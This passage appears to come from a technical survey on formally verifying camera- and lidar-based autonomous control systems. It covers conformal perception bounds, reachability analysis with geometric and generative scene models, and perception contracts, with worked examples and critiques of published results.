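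### Bounds that depend on the state

Perception often gets worse in particular places, which different runs may reach at different times. If some runs enter a dark tunnel at step 20 and others at step 30, a bound that depends only on time must be large at every step when any run might be inside. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the state space into M regions and computes a bound for each. A trajectory's score in each region it visits is its largest perception error there. The conformal bound for a region has a failure rate of α/M, so the total failure rate over all regions is at most α. With seven regions and a total failure rate of at most 5%, each region needs scores from at least 139 trajectories.

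A reachability analysis then uses these bounds to compute, for each time step, a set that contains every state the system can reach. The analysis is a worst-case calculation with known dynamics and no probabilities. A trajectory can leave its reachable sets only if the perception error exceeded the bound at some earlier point, so the probability of leaving is also at most α.

In the scalar system with K = 1.2, let the error bound be 0.05 for positions below 0.5 and 0.2 above that. If the vehicle starts near the middle and receives the commands 0.3 and 0.6, its position is first between 0.24 and 0.36 and then between 0.54 and 0.66. A second command of 0.6 widens the range of possible positions to 0.36–0.84, because the error bound is now 0.2. This range crosses 0.5, so the analysis has to split it and follow both parts. Such splits can multiply at every step, which slows the computation.

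The locations of the boundaries matter a great deal, so Waite and colleagues search for good ones with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many random partitions and combines and alters them. It favours small bounds in regions that the system visits often and early, since an early error in the reachable set grows over the remaining steps. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025), the regions can span several dimensions and have unequal shares of the failure rate. A region with a few very large errors gets a larger share of the 5%, so that its bound can exclude those errors. The method also merges similar parts of the reachable set to limit the number of splits.

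Geng and colleagues merge any region that has no calibration data with the neighbour that has the smallest bound. The average guarantee still holds because few trajectories enter such regions, but the bound there is not based on any perception measurements from the region itself.

### Results for a hill-climbing car and a racing car

Both papers use Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car has to roll up one hill to gain enough momentum to climb the other. A neural network estimates the car's position from an image, and the controller receives the true velocity. Waite and colleagues recorded 4,000 trajectories of up to 90 steps with blurred images, but had trained the network on images without blur. They used 500 trajectories to choose the regions, 1,500 to compute the bounds and 2,000 for testing.

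With a single bound for all states, the widest reachable set was 0.939 units, more than half the length of the 1.8-unit track. Seven regions of equal size reduced it to 0.203, and seven optimised regions to 0.115. The time-based method of Cleaveland and colleagues gave 0.225 and took a fifth of the computing time. In the later paper, the time-based method improved to 0.177 with more data for choosing its weights, so state-dependent bounds reduced the widest set by about a third relative to that method, rather than by about half as in the earlier comparison.

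The calibration trajectories started anywhere between −0.55 and −0.45, but these reachable sets cover only starting positions between −0.51 and −0.49, a fifth of that range. If the failure rate is 5% over the whole range, it could still be 25% in that fifth. As with the doctor's predictions, marginal coverage therefore does not guarantee conditional coverage in the published results.

Geng and colleagues also test a one-tenth-scale racing car that perceives a corridor with lidar instead of a camera. For each task, the table shows the total size of the reachable sets over all steps, for the partition and the time-based variant with the smallest sets. Failures are test trajectories on which the perception error exceeded its bound at least once.

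| Task | Type of bound | Total size of sets | Failures | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | seven regions | 4.360 | 4.8% | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car | time-based | 5.508 | 5.8% | 48 hours |
| Racing car | nine regions | 2.456 m² | 2.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car | time-based | 2.469 m² | 5.4% | 196 hours |

For Mountain Car, the sets from regional bounds were 21% smaller in total than those from time-based bounds, but took five times as long to compute. With only two regions, they were over 70% larger. For the racing car, the sets differed in size by only half a percent, but the regional bounds failed less than half as often, and the proven distance from the nearest wall was 20.95 cm instead of 19.82 cm. Dividing the failure rate unequally made little difference in either task.

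With 2,000 test trajectories, a measured failure rate of 5.8% is compatible with a true rate of 5%, so neither method failed its guarantee. The calibration and test images had the same kind of blur, so the test shows that conformal bounds can hold when a perception map is used outside its training conditions, but not whether they hold when conditions change after calibration.

### When the bound changes the controller

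The guarantee applies only to new trajectories from the same controller that produced the calibration trajectories. Waite and colleagues meet this condition by fixing the controller beforehand and using the bound only to verify it. If verification fails and an engineer changes the controller, the guarantee no longer applies.

Suppose the lane in the scalar system ends at 1, and the perception error is at most 0.02 for positions up to 0.5 but reaches 0.3 beyond that. Calibration runs with commands up to 0.4 never go past 0.424, so they give a bound of 0.02. With that bound, commands up to 1 − 1.2 × 0.02 = 0.976 seem safe, but at a command of 0.976, an error of 0.3 can put the next position at 1.336, outside the lane.

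Sometimes the safety margin itself causes the failure. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same problem with an error in the dynamics model. A vehicle's position x has to stay above the edge at zero. The model is x' = u, but the true dynamics are x' = −(1 + x) u, so a positive input pushes the vehicle towards the edge. The calibration controller always applies a negative input and is safe. With an input of −0.5 for one second and starting positions between 0 and 1, the 95% bound on the model error is 2.11. A barrier filter with this margin and α(h) = h then requires an input of at least 2.11 − x. This input is meant to push the vehicle away from the edge, but every trajectory crosses it within 0.43 seconds. A model with the wrong sign is an extreme case, but the bound was statistically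 correct for the controller that produced the data.

### Remedies and their cost

Recording new trajectories with the new controller restores the guarantee only if that controller then stays the same. If the controller depends on the bound, the new data change the bound, which changes the controller again. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, address this problem for a car among pedestrians who react to it. Their method updates the controller in episodes and keeps each change small enough to bound its effect.

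The method starts from a safety radius that is known to be large enough, say 2 metres around a pedestrian's predicted path. Data from the first episode may show that 1.2 metres would have been enough for the current controller. But a smaller radius lets the car drive closer, and the pedestrian may react. If each metre of reduction can shift the pedestrian's path by at most 0.5 metres, solving r = 1.2 + 0.5 (2 − r) gives a safe new radius of 1.47 metres. If the possible shift were 5 metres per metre of reduction, the new radius would be 1.87 metres, and the radius would shrink much more slowly.

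That limit on the shift comes from Lipschitz constants for both the car and the pedestrian, so the method again needs a smoothness assumption. The limit can also grow rapidly with the length of the plan. In the scalar system without feedback, changing every input by 0.001 can move the position by about 45 after 50 steps. Each episode also needs fresh data. For a failure rate of 5% and a 1% chance of an unlucky calibration set, the formula in the 2025 paper requires at least 922 trajectories, although an exact calculation would need only 90. The 2026 paper applies the same idea to barrier filters by limiting how much the model error may grow from one controller to the next.

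*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also starts from a safe controller, but limits how much more likely the new controller may make any trajectory. If no trajectory becomes more than three times as likely, a failure rate of 1% can rise to at most 3%. The method adjusts this limit directly, so the actual probability ratio doesn't have to be estimated. Both controllers must choose their inputs partly at random, because two deterministic controllers that act differently have no finite ratio. The ratios also multiply over time, so if each input is at most 1.1 times as likely as before, a sequence of 50 inputs can be about 117 times as likely.

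A different approach assumes that a new controller changes which states the vehicle visits, but not how perception behaves at a given state. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) makes this assumption for predictions of other agents' motion and calibrates region by region. The new controller may still visit difficult states more often within a region, so the method adds a margin. If the probability of any set of errors changes by at most 3 percentage points, calibrating for 98% coverage still gives at least 95%. The engineer has to know a limit on this change, even though the new controller may not have run yet.

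Computing a separate bound at each grid position avoids the problem within regions, because the distribution of images at a fixed state doesn't depend on which controller brought the vehicle there. But the number of images needed grows quickly. A failure rate of 0.1% per step requires 999 images at each position, or 9.3 million for a grid with 21 positions along each of three coordinates. A planner that favors positions with low bounds will also tend to select those where the calibration images happened to have small errors, so the bounds need a further margin.

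Adaptive conformal prediction, which needs no second controller for comparison, raises the bound after each failure and lowers it slightly after each success, so that the long-run share of failures approaches 5%. But the failures may all occur in the same curve. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also point out that the method generally doesn't give the probability that a particular run will be safe.

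In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2025) calibrate object detectors for robots in new environments and claim a guarantee that remains valid when the detector's outputs change which states the robot visits. One score that achieves this is the largest error over all positions in an environment, including those the robot never visits. If 19 calibration environments and a new one are exchangeable, the largest of the 19 scores bounds the error everywhere in the new environment with 95% probability, and the controller can use that bound without invalidating it. However, computing the score requires finding the largest error in each calibration environment, including errors at positions between those where the engineer took images.

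## Bounds computed from a model of the camera and scene

A tester who knows the geometry of an environment can calculate what the camera would record at any position instead of taking photographs, which could never cover every position. For example, the standard dimensions of a road sign and the known focal length of a calibrated camera determine which pixels the sign covers from any pose (the camera's position and orientation). The tester can therefore enclose all images from a small range of poses in one set and bound the perception map's output over that set.

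### From a pose cell to a reachable set

The calculation has five steps:

1. Divide the region of poses into small cells, each covering, say, 10 cm of sideways position and one degree of heading.
2. For each cell, calculate a range for every pixel that contains the pixel's value at every pose in the cell.
3. Pass these ranges through the perception network, layer by layer, to obtain a range for its output.
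4. Compare the output range with the poses in the cell. The largest possible difference is the error bound for that cell.
5. Use the output range and the dynamics to find every cell that the vehicle can reach at the next step, and repeat.

The error bound holds at every pose in the cell. It does not require an assumed limit on how fast the error changes with pose, because the model supplies the images at all poses between any two.

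Researchers call the third step neural-network verification. The weighted sums in a network are easy to bound, but the activation function ReLU has a bend at zero. If a unit's input lies between −1 and 3, a verifier can replace the bend with an upper line from (−1, 0) to (3, 3) and a lower line. At an input of 1, the true output is 1, but the upper line allows 1.5. The bounds remain valid, but this slack accumulates from layer to layer. A smaller cell leaves fewer units whose input range includes zero, so the bounds are tighter.

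### How far a marker can move in the image

In the pinhole camera model, a point at a distance Z ahead of the camera and X to the side appears

u = f X / Z

pixels from the image centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, used a camera with a focal length of 8 mm and pixels 15 micrometres wide, so f is about 533. If this camera moves 10 cm sideways, a marker 10 metres ahead shifts by 5.3 pixels. Turning the camera by one degree shifts it by 9.3 pixels.

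A cell usually covers a range in several coordinates. Suppose the marker is 1.9 to 2 metres to the side and 9.5 to 10.5 metres ahead. Its image lies between 96.5 and 112.3 pixels from the centre, so the enclosure has to allow for a band about 16 pixels wide. Halving the cell in both coordinates reduces the band to about 8 pixels but splits the cell into four.

To illustrate the remaining steps with the scalar system, suppose the camera faces a wall 10 metres away that is black to the left of the lane's middle and white to the right. For each metre the vehicle moves right, the boundary moves 53.3 pixels left in the image, so each row gains 53.3 white pixels. The perception map adds up the brightness of one row and converts the sum to the vehicle's exact position.

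For the cell from 0.4 to 0.5, 21 of the pixels to the left of the image centre are white at every position, and the next six can take a range of values. The total is between 21.3 and 26.7, so the output lies between 0.4 and 0.5. Because these ranges do not link each output to its position, the error bound is 0.1, the width of the cell, although the true error is zero.

With K = 1.2 and a constant command of 0.45, the next position is within 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.12 of the command, or between 0.33 and 0.57. This range overlaps three cells, and from each of them the next position lies in the same range, so the vehicle stays there at all later steps. Without cells, the error bound over this range would be 0.24, and the reachable set would grow at every step. Cells of 1 cm would narrow the range to between 0.438 and 0.462, but there would be ten times as many.

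This method would also find the flawed band around 0.5, which random test images can miss. If the network outputs 0 for even one image from the cell, its output range for that cell includes 0, however narrow the band is. The error bound for the cell would then be at least about 0.5, and the proof would correctly fail.

### Scenes with several moving parts

Most scenes contain several objects that move in different ways, which makes them harder to enclose than a single moving boundary. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) divides the image into parts and treats each one separately. Its hardest example is Acrobot, a simulated pair of linked arms. The first arm rotates about a fixed point and the second about the end of the first, so the second arm's image depends on both angles.

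Each part has a mask α that gives the share of each pixel it covers. For every pixel, an existing tool called DeepG finds two linear functions of the part's rotation and displacement, one that never exceeds the true value and one that never falls below it. The method then blends the parts into one image. For a single part in front of a background, the blended pixel is

α × part + (1 − α) × background

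Suppose a white pole of brightness 1 covers between 20% and 60% of a pixel, and the background has brightness 0.5. The blended brightness is between 0.6 and 0.8. Bounding the pole's and background's contributions separately would give a wider range, 0.4 to 1.0, because it would allow the pole to cover 60% of the pixel while the background fills 80%. Bounds that are linear in the pole's angle can preserve part of the dependence between the two contributions.

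Estornell and colleagues pass the blended bounds through the controller with CROWN, a verifier that also works with linear bounds, and then through the dynamics. Their networks map pixels directly to actions, so CROWN gives a range of actions instead of a bound on perception error. The image bounds would also work for a separate perception map.

They tested the method on Acrobot, on a pendulum, and on CartPole, a cart that balances a pole. The controllers were six-layer networks that received colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. For all three systems, the method produced useful reachable sets several steps ahead. According to Estornell and colleagues, earlier methods could not do this for even one step on CartPole or Acrobot. The table gives the time in seconds to bound the images from one set of states at one step:

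| Image size in pixels | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.12 | 2.48 | 2.34 |
| 25 × 25 | 0.36 | 4.83 | 4.92 |
| 50 × 50 | 1.13 | 5.96 | 6.03 |
| 100 × 100 | 4.32 | 17.28 | 26.20 |

A hundred times as many pixels multiplied the time by 7 to 36, so resolution alone is not prohibitive. The number of cells is a bigger problem. At 17 seconds per step, following 10,000 CartPole cells for 20 steps would take about 40 days on one machine.

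The reachable sets also became looser with each step and tended to be looser for larger images. The effect of image size was strongest for Acrobot. Larger images may be harder to bound, but each resolution had its own controller, and the one for large images may have behaved less predictably. The experiments cannot separate these explanations.

The approach requires a scene that an engineer can divide into parts with known motions. In a simulator, the model can match the images exactly. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that real scenes would need a further guarantee linking the simulation to reality.

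### Pose estimation from a known target

Santa Cruz and colleagues (January 2026) work with real targets whose shape is publicly known, such as road signs and runway markings. They assume that the target is flat, that the camera's focal length and resolution are known, and that every pixel is either 0 or 1. The target must be fully in view, and only a limited number of pixels may differ from the ideal image.

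Their geometric generative model calculates this ideal image for any pose. It is structured as a neural network but needs no training, because its weights are calculated from the camera's parameters and the corners of the target. The model first projects the corners of each polygon with the pinhole equations. It then calculates one signed number per edge for each pixel, which shows which side of the edge the pixel is on. A pixel lies inside a convex polygon if these signs all agree. They agree exactly when the sum of the absolute values equals the absolute value of the sum, which simple network layers can test. Finally, the model combines the polygons into one image.

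The perception map is an ordinary network, the encoder, trained on these generated images. To bound its error, Santa Cruz and colleagues do not pass sets of images through it. They evaluate it on a grid of poses and extend the result with Lipschitz constants:

error ≤ (δ + η)(L_dec L_enc + 1) + ε

Here ε is the largest error on the grid, η is the grid spacing, and L_dec and L_enc are the constants of the image generator and the encoder. The term δ is the largest distance between two poses that produce the same image. The bound follows from the same argument that extends bounds from training points to their surroundings, but uses calculated images instead of photographs. If n pixels are wrong, the bound grows by L_enc √n.

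With a spacing of 50 mm and 5 degrees, no two poses on either grid produced the same image, so the calculation used δ = 0. The results were:

| Target | Poses on the grid | Largest error on the grid | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-vehicle sign | 1.58 million | 375 mm, 16.0° | 434 mm, 21.8° |
| Runway markings, scaled down | 5.83 million | 1,963 mm, 24.5° | 2,033 mm, 31.5° |

The runway bound is too large to be useful. The camera was between 1.2 and 4 metres from the markings and at most 0.6 metres off centre in each of the other two directions. An estimator that ignored the image and always chose the middle of this region would be wrong by at most 1.64 metres and 20 degrees. The encoder's median error was only 128 mm, so a few poses with very large errors determine the bound.

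The allowance for poses between the grid points is also doubtful. A binary pixel switches from 0 to 1 at some pose, so an arbitrarily small movement can change the image by a distance of 1. The generator therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant. Santa Cruz and colleagues use L_dec = 1 without deriving it. If that value were correct, no movement of less than a millimetre could change a pixel. A chain of such movements connects any two poses in the region, so every pose would produce the same image. This contradicts their finding that all the grid images differ.

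The stated value of L_enc for the sign, 0.165, probably refers to rescaled outputs. Two binary images of 640 by 480 pixels are at most √307,200, or 554, apart, so with this constant the encoder's estimates could vary by at most 91 mm. The poses, however, cover distances from 35 cm to 1.5 metres. If the outputs were rescaled, the true allowance in millimetres is larger than the stated one.

The tests on generated images could not reveal this problem because all the test poses came from the grid. Computing a set that encloses all the images from each grid cell, and passing that set through the encoder, would avoid both constants. But a turn of 5 degrees shifts the target by about 47 pixels, so the enclosures would be very loose. Halving the spacing in all six coordinates would multiply the number of cells by 64. At the reported speeds, generating one image per cell would then take four days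 for the sign and 132 days for the runway.

Santa Cruz and colleagues also compared the encoder with standard methods that calculate pose from matched corners. On the sign, the best of these methods had a median position error of 3.7 mm, compared with 57 mm for the encoder, but it found an acceptable pose in only 84% of the images, and its orientation was sometimes wrong by as much as 66 degrees. The sign is a triangle with its corners cut off, so it looks the same after a 120-degree turn. The encoder avoids this ambiguity because the permitted region excludes the other two orientations.

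For scenes with other objects, the method divides the poses into cells and calculates a mask for each cell, the union of the target's images from all poses in that cell. Blacking out everything outside the mask removes most of the clutter. A detector then generates images for poses near the estimate and accepts the target only if one of these images matches the filtered image. A laboratory test with real images of the runway markings used 27 cells and recorded 1,320 frames. The paper shows the errors for 12 of these frames, all within the certified bound.

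### Learned models of the scene

Asphalt, skid marks and trees have no simple geometric description, so researchers in earlier work trained a network to generate the images. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) did this in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* for a light aircraft that taxis along a runway using a camera on its wing.

They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. In a GAN, one network generates images while a second learns to distinguish them from the training images. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two latent variables. These are numbers without a fixed meaning that account for differences between images from the same state, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. Connecting the generator to the perception network gives a single network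 with four inputs, which existing verifiers can handle.

Katz and colleagues divided the states into 16,384 cells and calculated the possible steering angles for each. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. The proof applies only to images that the generator can produce.

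The problem also had to be made smaller. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) lists the simplifications. The original colour images had 200 by 360 pixels (216,000 numbers), while the perception network received a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels (128 numbers). The proof also replaced the GAN with a smaller network that imitated it.

Katz and colleagues measured how well the generator covers the training images by calculating the distance from each one to the nearest image the generator can produce. An engineer could enlarge the enclosures by the largest of these distances, but this would cover only the images in the dataset. A conformal bound on the distance would also cover new images with a chosen probability. Katz and colleagues left other weather conditions and times of day to future work.

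Latent variables also make the bounds looser, because a verifier has to allow for every combination of their values, including combinations that produce unrealistic images. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) remove the latent variables in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, so that each state produces exactly one image. On four simulated tasks, the ranges for the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. They also train the generator so that the controller acts on its images as it would on the real ones. In Mountain Car, this reduced the average error in the action from 0.248 to 0.018 but made the images slightly less accurate.

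The choice of verifier matters too. For a simulated braking car, Geng, Li and colleagues compared four methods on the same ten sets of starting states:

| Method | Width of the range for the safety margin | Time per set |
|---|---|---|
| Separate interval for each number | 1.96 | 0.13 seconds |
| Fast linear bounds | 0.62 | 1.9 seconds |
| CROWN | 0.23 | 98 seconds |
| Star sets, which describe ranges by linear constraints | 0.21 | 149 seconds |

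They chose the fast linear bounds because splitting a cell and running a fast method again can achieve more than running a slower method once. They split each inconclusive cell either where simulations predict the boundary between safe and unsafe states, or along the coordinate that most changes the controller's actions. In CartPole, this reduced the inconclusive share of the starting states from 21.88% to 8.18% in the same computing time.

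A generator that produces only one image per state cannot represent a change in lighting. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, restore the latent variables but give each one a physical meaning, such as a lighting condition. A range of latent values corresponds to a range of conditions that an engineer can name. Their verification is conservative because it lets these conditions change freely at every step, whereas real lighting cannot change from daylight to dusk in a twentieth of a second.

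For colour images of an emergency braking scene, Akinwande and colleagues' generator scored 0.82 for structural similarity, where identical images score 1. A GAN with 130 times as many parameters scored 0.49. The images had only 32 by 32 pixels and came from a simulator. The researchers say no formal guarantee connects the generator to the camera it replaces.

They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With an existing GAN for grey images, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found an unsafe trajectory in each of the other 3,464. The earlier method of Cai, Fan and Bak had left 38% of the cells undecided. The computation took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor. For colour images with the new generator, they had decided over 80% of the cells after 550 hours.

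A more accurate perception network can be harder to verify. Akinwande and colleagues verified 120 cells in ten hours with a small convolutional network whose average distance error was 38 cm. With a much larger network that had an attention mechanism and an average error of 17 cm, they verified only 10 cells in the same time. An engineer may therefore have to accept larger typical errors to get a proven limit.

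### Trusting the model or the smoothness constants

With sampled photographs, an engineer has to assume a slope bound or Lipschitz constant that the data cannot confirm. With a geometric model, the assumptions are easier to check, because the engineer can measure the marker with a ruler and calibrate the camera. The bounds can also allow for small errors in these measurements. If the focal length may be off by 1%, a point 100 pixels from the image centre may be off by one pixel, so widening the range of its possible positions by one pixel on each side restores the guarantee.

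Anything the model omits is harder to allow for. If a camera turns at 30 degrees per second and exposes each image for 10 milliseconds, every edge smears across about 3 pixels. A model with sharp edges doesn't include such images, so the proof doesn't cover them. It also doesn't cover glare, a faded sign or a van parked in front of the sign. Santa Cruz and colleagues state that a large obstruction or a general change in the light exceeds their pixel allowance.

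Photographs include blur, wear and the lighting at the time, even if nobody thought to model them, but they leave gaps between the sampled poses. The model covers every pose but includes only the effects its designer put in. A learned generator has both kinds of weakness, because it omits conditions missing from its training images and its accuracy between training states again depends on assuming smoothness.

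Comparing camera images with the generated ones during operation can expose some of these failures. The detector of Santa Cruz and colleagues rejects an image that matches none of the generated ones, so a van in front of the sign would normally cause a missing measurement rather than a wrong one. If the images are noisy, the detector has to allow some differences, and it could then accept another object as the target. The vehicle also needs a safe way to continue without the measurement.

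Geometric models are therefore easiest to justify where an operator controls the scene, as on a landing pad with printed markers and fixed lighting. On a public street, there is no clear limit to the effects the model would have to include.

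## Working back from the error the task can tolerate

An engineer can also start from the task, first calculating which perception errors the closed loop tolerates at each state and then testing whether the perception map's errors stay within those limits. The calculation uses only the dynamics, the controller and the safety requirement, so it requires no model of the camera. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois developed this approach and called it perception contracts.

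### The two conditions of a contract

A perception contract M assigns to each state x a set M(x) of permitted perception outputs. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it by two conditions:

- Conformance: at every state in a given region, and in every environment in a given range, the actual output of the perception map lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the system meets its safety requirement whichever outputs from M(x) the controller receives.

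Conformance and the correctness check together imply that the real system is safe. At each step the system produces an output that the contract permits, so the check has already covered its next state. Conformance has to hold at every state the system can reach, but the contract is also supposed to limit which states those are. To avoid circularity, Li and colleagues start from a very rough outer estimate of the reachable states. They can then use the contract to prove a much tighter limit.

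For the scalar system with K = 0.7, suppose the lane ends at 1 on either side. The next position is 1.2x − 0.7p, where p is the perception output, and it must lie between −1 and 1. Solving for p gives the contract:

| Position | Permitted outputs | Permitted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.43 to 1.43 | −1.43 to 1.43 |
| 0.5 | −0.57 to 2.29 | −1.07 to 1.79 |
| 1 | 0.29 to 3.14 | −0.71 to 2.14 |

At the right-hand edge, the map may exaggerate the offset by 2.14 but understate it by only 0.71. This controller's error gain is 1.4, which gives a limit of 1/1.4 = 0.71 for errors of either sign at every position. The contract is equally strict in the worst case and looser everywhere else.

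*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) describes the same pattern for a car, which tolerates larger errors in the middle of the lane than at its edge. Each contract is a logical formula over pairs of true and estimated values. One program proposes a formula, written as a decision tree, that includes all the pairs in the data. Another searches for an unsafe pair that the formula permits and returns it as a counterexample. The two programs repeat this until no counterexample remains.

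### From an invariant to a tolerance

The correctness check usually relies on an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) divides the states into cells and computes one tolerance for each. A linear regression of the actual outputs on the true values gives the centre of the permitted set of outputs. An optimiser then finds the smallest distance from this centre to any output that would take the system out of the invariant from some state in the cell, and the set's radius is just below that distance.

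The regression accounts for systematic errors. If a map in the scalar system typically overestimates offsets by 20%, the permitted set is centred at 1.2x instead of x. This centre is further from the dangerous low outputs, so the radius can be larger.

Hsieh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated electric car that uses the neural network LaneNet to find its lane. They required that a tracking error, which combines offset and heading, never increase from one step to the next, rather than using the lane boundary directly. Control engineers call a function that proves stability this way a Lyapunov function. In the scalar system with K = 0.7, the same requirement permits perception errors between −0.71x and 2.14x when the offset x is positive. At an offset of 1 cm, the map may understate the position by at most 7 mm. At zero offset the map must be exact, so any cell that contains zero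 gets a radius of zero.

The car's results show this effect. In a band of cells where offset and heading cancel out, few of LaneNet's outputs lay within the permitted sets. With the finest partition, 160 cells covering 1.2 metres and 15 degrees to each side, several cells had over 90% of their outputs within the sets. Smaller cells help because one radius has to work for every state in its cell. The share of outputs within the sets also rose when the test images showed only two-lane roads rather than three types of road. Results were similar for a farm robot driving between rows of crops.

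Hsieh and colleagues consider the failures near the centre less of a problem, since the car is already in the middle of its lane and pointing the right way. That is reasonable in practice, but the proof needs the condition to hold in every cell, so these failures leave a gap. A looser requirement closes it by letting the offset vary freely within 0.1 of the middle and requiring it to shrink only outside that range. The scalar system then tolerates any error below 0.071.

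Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, include such a target region in the definition. For every permitted output, a Lyapunov function must decrease at all states outside the region. In their example, an aircraft lands by camera, and being in the target region means being within 3.6 metres of its reference path, a figure they take from the US Federal Aviation Administration. They check the condition on a fine grid of states with CROWN, the verifier that propagates linear bounds.

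### Testing conformance

Correctness can be proved logically, but conformance depends on the camera. Astorga and colleagues argue that conformance cannot be proved formally because there is no formal description of which images belong to which true state. They recommend extensive tests with field images and synthetic images of rare events.

Such tests measure the share of outputs that lie within the contract. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading this share as the probability that the system is safe, because the test distribution may differ from the one in operation. Like any test-set average, the share can also miss a narrow flaw such as the band around 0.5.

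Testing against the contract can catch errors that watching for accidents would miss. A car on a dry road may recover from a bad estimate that would have sent it off a wet road. Astorga and colleagues point out that the estimate breaks the contract in both cases, so a test on the dry road is enough to expose the problem. This works only where another sensor supplies the true position.

Li, Yang and colleagues learn the whole contract from data. An ordinary regression gives the centre, and a quantile regression gives a radius that varies with the state and covers a chosen share of the samples. They use Hoeffding's inequality to set the number of samples, which is about 34,500 for a true conformance of 90%, a margin of one percentage point and a failure probability of 0.1%. The inequality applies only to a contract fixed before sampling, but they use the same samples to fit the contract and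 to measure its conformance. The effect of this reuse is probably small with so many samples and a simple regression, though a fresh test set would remove the doubt.

### Searching for safe environments

A contract that covers all kinds of weather may be too loose to prove anything. The algorithm of Li, Yang and colleagues therefore searches for a smaller range of environments in which a proof succeeds:

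1. Learn a contract from images across the current range of environments.
2. Compute every state the system could reach if the controller received any permitted output.
3. If all these states meet the requirement, stop and return the contract with its range of environments.
4. If only some of them do, split the starting states into smaller sets, remove the environments with the largest perception errors, and begin again.
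5. If at some moment none of them do, return the starting states and environments as a counterexample.

The approach has been applied to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera and a simulated drone that flies through gates. The aircraft approaches the runway from 2.3 kilometres away on a three-degree slope. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric method calculates the aircraft's pose from them. The drone uses a particle filter, which combines each image with earlier ones.

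| | Aircraft | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Environment | ambient light, angle of the sun | ambient light, fog |
| Required conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Conformance of the final contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance during new simulated runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe runs in accepted environments | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs in rejected environments | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

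The accepted environments for the aircraft form an irregular region. The algorithm removed much of the range with dim or very bright ambient light. It also removed a patch with almost normal ambient light, where sun glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. At the same sun angles but with weaker ambient light, the sun made up for the dimness and perception worked. Testing light and sun angle one at a time could easily have missed both effects.

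The algorithm returned a counterexample for a wider set of starting positions, with altitudes from 100 to 140 metres instead of 118 to 122. All 30 simulations from the states and environments it identified violated the requirement.

These experiments show that the search separates good conditions from bad ones, but not that the aircraft is safe in the conditions it accepts. The proof requires full conformance, and the contract has 92.4%. Each simulated landing produced about 1,000 observations, so even at 98.6% conformance about 14 fell outside the contract. One of the 30 landings left the computed reachable set, though it still met the requirement. Thirty safe runs alone establish only that the failure rate is below 10%, with 95% confidence.

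In the 2025 study, Li, Ji and colleagues repeat the search with Lyapunov contracts. They run it on simulator images and on Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and up to moderate snow. They report that the algorithm found a contract and a range of environments for both kinds of image.

Engineers call such a range an operating design domain, the conditions under which a designer claims the system works. Hsieh and colleagues propose contracts as a scientific basis for specifying it. They cite the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which published a concept paper on machine learning in 2021, as one of the regulators drawing up rules for autonomous systems. They also want designers, testers and auditors to be able to understand the contracts, so they use one linear formula and one radius per cell. An auditor would still need to know the conformance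 within the domain, because a boundary drawn at 90% conformance gives much weaker assurance than one drawn at 99.99%.

### Correcting the output before it reaches the controller

A contract lists the possible outputs for a known state, but in operation only the output is known. Miao and colleagues therefore invert the contract to find every state for which it permits a given output. If a contract allows errors of up to 0.2 and the output is 0.5, the true position lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Their method picks the riskiest of the possible states, and the controller acts as though the vehicle were in that state.

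*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2024) learns such a set from data, so that it contains the true value with high probability. Miao and colleagues use a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, and obtain the set by running the network repeatedly on the same output. They trained it on 5,000 pairs of true states and outputs from three hours of simulated driving.

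Their theorem states that the corrected system never leaves its invariant if two assumptions hold. The set must always contain the true state, and any input that is safe for a riskier state must also be safe for a less risky one. The second assumption suits a car following another, because braking hard enough for the shortest possible gap is also enough for a longer one. It can fail for lane keeping, because a lane has two edges. In the scalar system with K = 1.2, suppose the set runs from −0.8 to 0.9. The riskiest position is 0.9, and its correction is −1.08. If the vehicle is actually at −0.8, that correction sends it to −2.04, far outside the lane. The method therefore needs sets narrow enough to lie on one side of the lane.

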